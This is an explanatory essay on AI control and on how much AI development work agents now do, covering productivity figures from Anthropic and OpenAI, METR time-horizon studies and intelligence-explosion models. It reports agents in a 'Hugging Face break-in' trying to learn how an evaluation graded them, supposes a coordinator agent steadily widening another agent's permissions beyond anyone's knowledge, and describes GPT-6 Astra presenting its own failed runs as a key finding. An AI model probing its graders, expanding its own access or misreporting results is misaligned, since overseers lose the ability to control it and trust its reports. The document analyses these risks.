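Owning an AI system secures at most one part of control, the ability to stop it, and that ability may be hard to use. An owner might not know that anything is wrong. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma argues that people can't contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. An owner who does know might be unable to run the business without the agents.

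Technology development raises a harder problem for the permissions argument, which assumes that people run the system that issues permissions. Login services, logs and security monitors are software too, and companies are giving the work of maintaining software to AI. Suppose a coordinator looks after a company's login service, and one of its helpers keeps failing because it lacks access to a database. The easiest repair is to widen the helper's permissions. The change passes the tests, and an AI reviewer approves it. After a year of such repairs, no employee can say which agents have access to what. The company still owns every machine and could cut the power, but it has lost the fine-grained control that permissions were supposed to provide.

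A defender of the argument can answer that people need to keep control of only a small part of the system. The logs, the emergency brake and the program that checks permissions can be simple enough for a few engineers to understand completely, even if AI writes everything else. Nadella similarly recommends that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence people use to judge it.

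*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a serious danger but acknowledges that delegation alone doesn't establish it. People may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A company could test some of this by switching out its main general-purpose model on an ordinary working day and seeing what breaks. The Stack reports that Nadella regards the ability to make that switch easily as a test of an organisation's sovereignty.

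This answer works for a company that has kept the controls separate and practised using them. Otherwise, owning the machines is weak evidence that the company controls what runs on them.

Some sceptics think the discussion focuses on the wrong danger. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that talk of rogue synthetic minds distorts people's understanding of computer systems and misdirects public concern. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan worries more about people. He mainly fears that AI will make it cheap to attack fragile computer systems, and that a few companies will exploit public alarm about AI to keep the technology to themselves. If he is right, humans could stay in control of AI while most people had little say over it. But routine maintenance alone could cause the login service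 to decay, even without a rogue mind or a power-hungry owner.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view

In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay had described a gradual increase in automation as more likely than such a singular moment. This condition matters because much of the case for losing control concerns what would happen if recursive self-improvement arrived. The framework offers less reassurance about that scenario, in which bottlenecks in AI research would matter a great deal.

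*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan made the larger revision in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before a model's wide release. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

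Kapoor and Narayanan still think that extra investment in control is more likely to help than extra investment in alignment. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. Solving it will require new research, tools that make existing techniques usable, and changes inside companies so that they adopt those tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace. Their position is compatible with their 2025 claim that control needs no breakthroughs, but it makes success depend much more on what companies and governments do.

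Kapoor and Narayanan also count the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that problems will become visible while they are still small. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known when they were far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces. But the public only hears about incidents that someone detected, so the public record might look the same if better-hidden ones had also occurred. Limits on access help here because they restrict an agent even when nobody notices what it is attempting.

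### Whether companies will keep the control they could have

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the difference between being able to control AI systems and actually controlling them. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the known methods, OpenAI could have kept control but failed to.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the relationship as a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

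C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The two have no common unit, so the formula is shorthand and can't be calculated. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, though safeguards that started with a comfortable margin may still be adequate. Even a constant gap may already be too wide. Those who say control is possible are describing how far people *could* raise C_control, but whether people will keep control depends on how far they actually raise it as capability grows.

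In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies have an economic reason to keep AI under control. Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so the risks of handing over larger tasks from end to end should discourage companies from ceding too much control. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive competitors. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets alone often fail to make companies careful. In steamboats, mining and meatpacking, companies competed by neglecting safety, and this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs.

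Social media is their example of a case that went worse. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so companies had less reason to prevent them, and regulators acted slowly. AI-run development could resemble either industry. If AI agents break into another company, there is an identifiable victim, and investigators can trace the break-in to the agents' owner. But when engineers at an AI company gradually stop understanding their own systems, there may be no victim until something fails, and customers can't see the problem when they choose a product. Market pressure is therefore likely to do the least to prevent this gradual loss.

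Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Gabe Weil also favours liability, but argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law would need three changes before it really held companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

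## How much technology work AI already does, and how much of it alone

As AI agents do more work with less human supervision, it matters more whether companies keep them under control. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI measuring themselves, and outsiders can check little of what the companies publish. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

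### Code at Anthropic

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts the lines in production that it can attribute to Claude. This count is conservative because it misses some of Claude's code, and the remaining lines include some that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a post that misread the 80% figure as a share of staff.

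In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality.

The two figures look odd together. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer used to merge, even though engineers have largely stopped typing code. Presumably much of that remainder is code that the attribution missed or that other programs generated. But the calculation also shows that AI's share can rise simply because the total grows, even if people write as much as before. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work employees did with Claude, such as building dashboards and exploring ideas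 that would not have been worth a person's time.

Some of the extra work is clearly valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

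### Agent labour at OpenAI

OpenAI counts the hours its agents run rather than the lines of code they write. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the people there worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The count includes agents that run at the same time and agents started by other agents. Two agents working on the same bug for an hour count as two agent-hours, and so does one agent spending two hours on an approach that fails. Like Anthropic's ratio of six agent-hours to every employee hour, the figure measures how much AI is running, which is useful for oversight, but not how much it achieves.

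The amount of computing OpenAI's researchers use suggests that they find the agents useful. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers' use had reached $23,000 a day by November.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

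That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A major decision, such as "drop the second experiment and double the budget of the third", can take about a dozen words, while the code that carries it out may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore account for a small share of tokens even if agents did a good deal of it. The result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its people set the priorities, but doesn't confirm it.

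Some of the best evidence that agents have replaced human work at OpenAI is that researchers now ask other people for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those requests.

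The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's computing power had also grown, so the agents were not the only cause. More experiments don't necessarily mean faster AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

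### Beyond the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI build the tools and get each new model first, so their figures are a poor guide to the rest of the software industry. Activity on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, is one sign of wider change. Developers made roughly a billion commits (saved sets of changes to a project) there in 2025. By the middle of 2026, GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year at that pace. Anthropic's study of who uses Claude Code found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

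Neither number measures how much of the industry's code AI writes. An agent may commit its work every few minutes where a developer would do so once or twice a day, so it can make many more commits without producing more software. A project can also count as having agent activity after an agent makes a single small fix.

Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but only 33% were affected in actual use in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The 33% comes from an Anthropic measure that combines the task lists in O\*NET with records of how people use Claude, among other data. Those records leave out work done with other companies' models, so 33% may be too low for AI as a whole. But a task counts as affected even if a person still does most of it.

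The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter standard: AI agents are given real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result in place of a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next-best model tested with it. Only some of the projects are technology work, such as web applications and data analysis. Others involve architecture, animation and audio.

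It is easier to document what AI can do in hardware and in running servers than how much of that work it does. Anthropic's models designed three electronic devices during testing, which shows that they can do some hardware design, but we can't infer from this how much of the world's chip design AI does.

Anthropic gives a good example of operations work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time among the running jobs until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days. But this was an AI company working on its own systems, and we can't tell from one repaired fault how much of the daily work of running the world's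 data centres AI does.

### How often people step in

In a survey, Anthropic's employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

Claude's independence has since grown quickly. In March 2026 it led 1% of the company's AI research and development work, with people supervising only at a high level. By August it led 26%. This figure measures Claude's independence better than its share of the work, because the other 74% can include tasks on which Claude did nearly everything under close direction. The people supervising the 26% may read a good deal or very little of what Claude produces.

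Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at what users ask. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude grades each session, counting it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. The grading covers only the session, so a fault that surfaces later doesn't lower the score. The mix of tasks also changes as users learn what to hand over, which Anthropic notes can cause short-term fluctuations.

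OpenAI's figures show more dependence on people, at least for longer work. Between January and July, its agents became more successful at tasks of nearly every length. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI agent classified the task outcomes, and the analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome that agent could not determine.

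Newer results are more uneven. In *The jagged frontier*, an update that OpenAI published in November, Udinmwen reports that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models for users. A company with these results could sensibly let agents watch a training run overnight and still need engineers to write its inference software.

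Counting interventions has its own problems. An engineer who types "use the newer dataset" is counted the same as one who replaces the agent's plan. A task with no interventions may have gone well, or nobody may have checked it. The counts also don't show whether people have time to check.

People still claim an advantage over AI in steering research, which means deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

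Anthropic had selected moments when people made poor choices. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, poor choices would have to make up more than about two thirds of them for the best model to do better than people overall. Few research teams are likely to choose poorly that often. A model that can spot a colleague's poor choices could still be very useful as an adviser, and the rise from 51% to 64% is informative because the test stayed the same.

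### Long projects run by teams of agents

The most impressive examples of independent work are projects in which teams of agents kept going for days. In the open-ended safety study that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The researchers scored each method by how much of the distance it covered:

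share of gap recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and they recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the humans would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. Their computing cost roughly $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

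Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role a human played, but in this case that role was large. People wrote the rubric that defined success, and the agents became very good at meeting it. Their result then failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, so the problem they had solved turned out to differ from the one Anthropic ultimately cares about.

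The mathematical projects were longer. The earlier of Anthropic's two Fermat projects ran for 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In both cases people chose the theorem, and the agents worked from a proof that human mathematicians had already found. Axiom's staff also directed the agents throughout.

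The safety study, like the Lean projects, had an automatic measure of success, so its agents could try thousands of things without asking anyone whether they were making progress. Decisions about what to build next quarter can't be checked automatically in this way.

The reported results are also a skewed sample. In a July note on how to measure AI's research ability, METR (2026) points out that people mostly report successes, and that it is hard to tell how much of a showcase result came from AI and how much from human effort.

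This is less of a problem in public contests, because everyone competes on the same task. METR (2026) studied the records in one contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records were credited jointly to a human and an AI agent. All four agents were specialised systems built for this sort of research, and METR called the contributions of AI agents so far "relatively shallow".

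AI does much better on Anthropic's in-house version of the task. The company asks each new release of Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the public contest, people had already removed the easy inefficiencies over many rounds, so further gains were harder to find. The two results can both be right, because AI was far better than people at improving code that had not been carefully optimized, but had only begun to contribute where experts had already done their best.

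### How long a task AI can finish

METR compares very different tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks at the time could measure.

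Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the plausible range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated rather than measured how long a person would need for many of them.

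*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times that METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that the paper did not test.

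The other reanalysis examines how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do a three-minute task is already close to doing a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step, although it is also a tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the increase in time horizon from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range. The later rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours is a smaller multiple, but it probably represents more progress than that comparison suggests.

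The tasks behind METR's chart may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. For the same models, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI's.

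OpenAI's twelve-minute horizon at an 80% success rate is compatible with agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. At a 50% success rate, the horizon would be somewhere near two hours. Real tasks of the same length vary a great deal, so an agent may complete many long ones and still fail at more than a fifth of the short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant to a company deciding what to leave unsupervised, and even that success rate is often too low. For example, a company wouldn't let an agent maintain a login service if one change in five went wrong.

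Naam answers several objections in an addendum to the essay. The conversion relies on a general index of AI capability, which may not be the right basis for estimating a horizon. Anthropic, which publishes less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Some of the tasks researchers assign may be impossible. This last objection could matter a lot, because if a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length. The true gap between the benchmark and real work is probably smaller than 33 times, but only a very large correction would close it.

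### Judgement and an employee's standard

METR has responded to such criticism by changing what it tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

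In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction has succeeded, and even then people may disagree. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these results were not surprising and that much more work of this kind is needed.

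Epoch AI ran the most realistic test in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that automating a task would be acceptable only at a score of 100%, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

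One of the errors would be dangerous in an automated laboratory. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who knew the setup would probably have caught this quickly, but in a chain of agents, the next agent might have designed an experiment to investigate the finding.

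Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although the first two lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a small research organisation whose tasks involve a lot of writing and design, so the result is weaker evidence of how well AI can maintain a large codebase, where automatic tests catch many errors before anyone has to judge the work.

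The test also becomes harder as AI improves, because Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Models could therefore keep failing the test while doing more and more of Epoch's daily work.

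## Whether AI-run development would accelerate or stall

AI agents already do much of the work of building AI, including most of the coding at Anthropic. If each improved model speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until no institution could keep up. But if the gains shrink from one model to the next, AI could do nearly all the work without progress becoming explosive.

### How the loop works

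An intelligence explosion driven by software would go through roughly these steps, as Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism:

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. Agents running the model write code and carry out experiments, which gives the company the equivalent of more and faster researchers.
3. This larger workforce finds better training data, algorithms and code.
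4. The company uses these to build a more capable model, or to run the existing one more cheaply.
5. A more capable model can do more of the research, and a cheaper one lets the company run more copies, so the workforce grows again.

Better software can feed back into AI development quickly because a company can put a new model to work almost immediately. Better chips would help too, but they take years to manufacture and install. Most of the debate is therefore about whether software improvements could lead to explosive progress on a roughly fixed stock of hardware.

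AI could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The calculation assumes models that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

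Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, for example, but people still did much of the work, and progress in chip design didn't become explosive. The AI loop might behave differently because AI could take over almost all the work in it.

### Frictions in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building its successors but part of each gain is lost to friction, so he expects progress to continue without runaway acceleration.

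One source of friction is work that AI can't speed up. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers with several processors, gives the effect. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so AI could not make it more than five times faster without also speeding up the rest of the work.

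The limit rises when AI learns to do more of the remaining work. If only 5 of the 100 days could not be automated, the project could become up to 20 times faster. Researchers can also use the time they save to test more ideas, so a project with the same unavoidable 20 days can answer more questions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR that some experiments at Anthropic had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but that AI now lets people test many more ideas.

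Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough causes an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But there is little data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much they would hold back the rest.

Training a frontier model is a slow step that can take three months or more, however many AI agents work on it. Developers can avoid some of this wait by training a finished model further, and more efficient methods let a model reach a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how much time these workarounds would save.

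Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a program can check the results. AI research partly allows this too, since an agent can change some training code and measure whether the model improves. In biology, models may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

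### The returns to research effort

Even if AI could do every research task, new ideas might become harder to find. In fields from computer hardware to agriculture, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI-run development would therefore accelerate only if the AI workforce grew fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty.

The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between the two. Chan and colleagues derive it from a standard economic model of innovation:

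dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up with extra labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. In the model, *E* is assumed to grow in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and *r* is λ/β.

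If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. While *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. The table shows how many months each doubling of software quality would take if the first took 4.5 months and β were 1.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
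| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses historical data to estimate *r* for three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 point towards acceleration. But the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

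Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how soon progress would be ten times as fast as today. On average across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The total is

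4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

or about a year and a half. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that *r* does not fall while software quality doubles eight or nine times, an improvement of several hundredfold. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between λ and β were 0.1 instead of 0.39, reaching the tenfold pace would take about five years.

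The historical data may also make *r* look too high. Computing power grew rapidly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some gains that seem to come from better software may have depended on bigger computers. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from a few algorithmic changes that work better at larger scale. An AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would gain less from such changes.

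Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training. They also treat a better model as equivalent to more researchers, but one excellent researcher may have ideas that a thousand mediocre ones never would. Finally, economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than explosive growth.

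### Whether computing power sets the limit

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers but no spare chips would have many ideas it could not test.

Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow. For example, if a team has to test each new training method on a model 1% as large as the one it plans to release, making the planned model ten times larger also makes every test model ten times larger. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the full training run by the same proportion.

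Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI could help them extrapolate better.

The size of the problem depends on how well extra labour makes up for scarce computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With this formula, ten times as much labour on the same computers makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of computing to test, extra labour would add nothing once the computers were fully occupied.

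AI companies can also buy more computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown, which was possible because they used only part of it. Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world produces. Raising money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case.

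The formulas for *r* treat software improvement as continuous, but companies develop models in rounds. In *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how the time between rounds could affect an explosion. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If training a new model still took three months, the software would have to double about six times during a single training run to keep that pace. The agents doing the research couldn't benefit from any improvement that needed a new model until the run finished. Progress might still come in large jumps, but it would be slower than the formula implies, and people would have some time to examine each model before the next one.

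### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on whether the loop has started. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

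The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" after considering other evidence.

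The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.9 figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole industry.

Combined figures can also mislead in the other direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose, which could happen without either company speeding up.

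Progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop, because one good idea can speed it up for a while without making the next one come sooner. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

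METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but its subjective estimate is that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% refers only to the increase in speed. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

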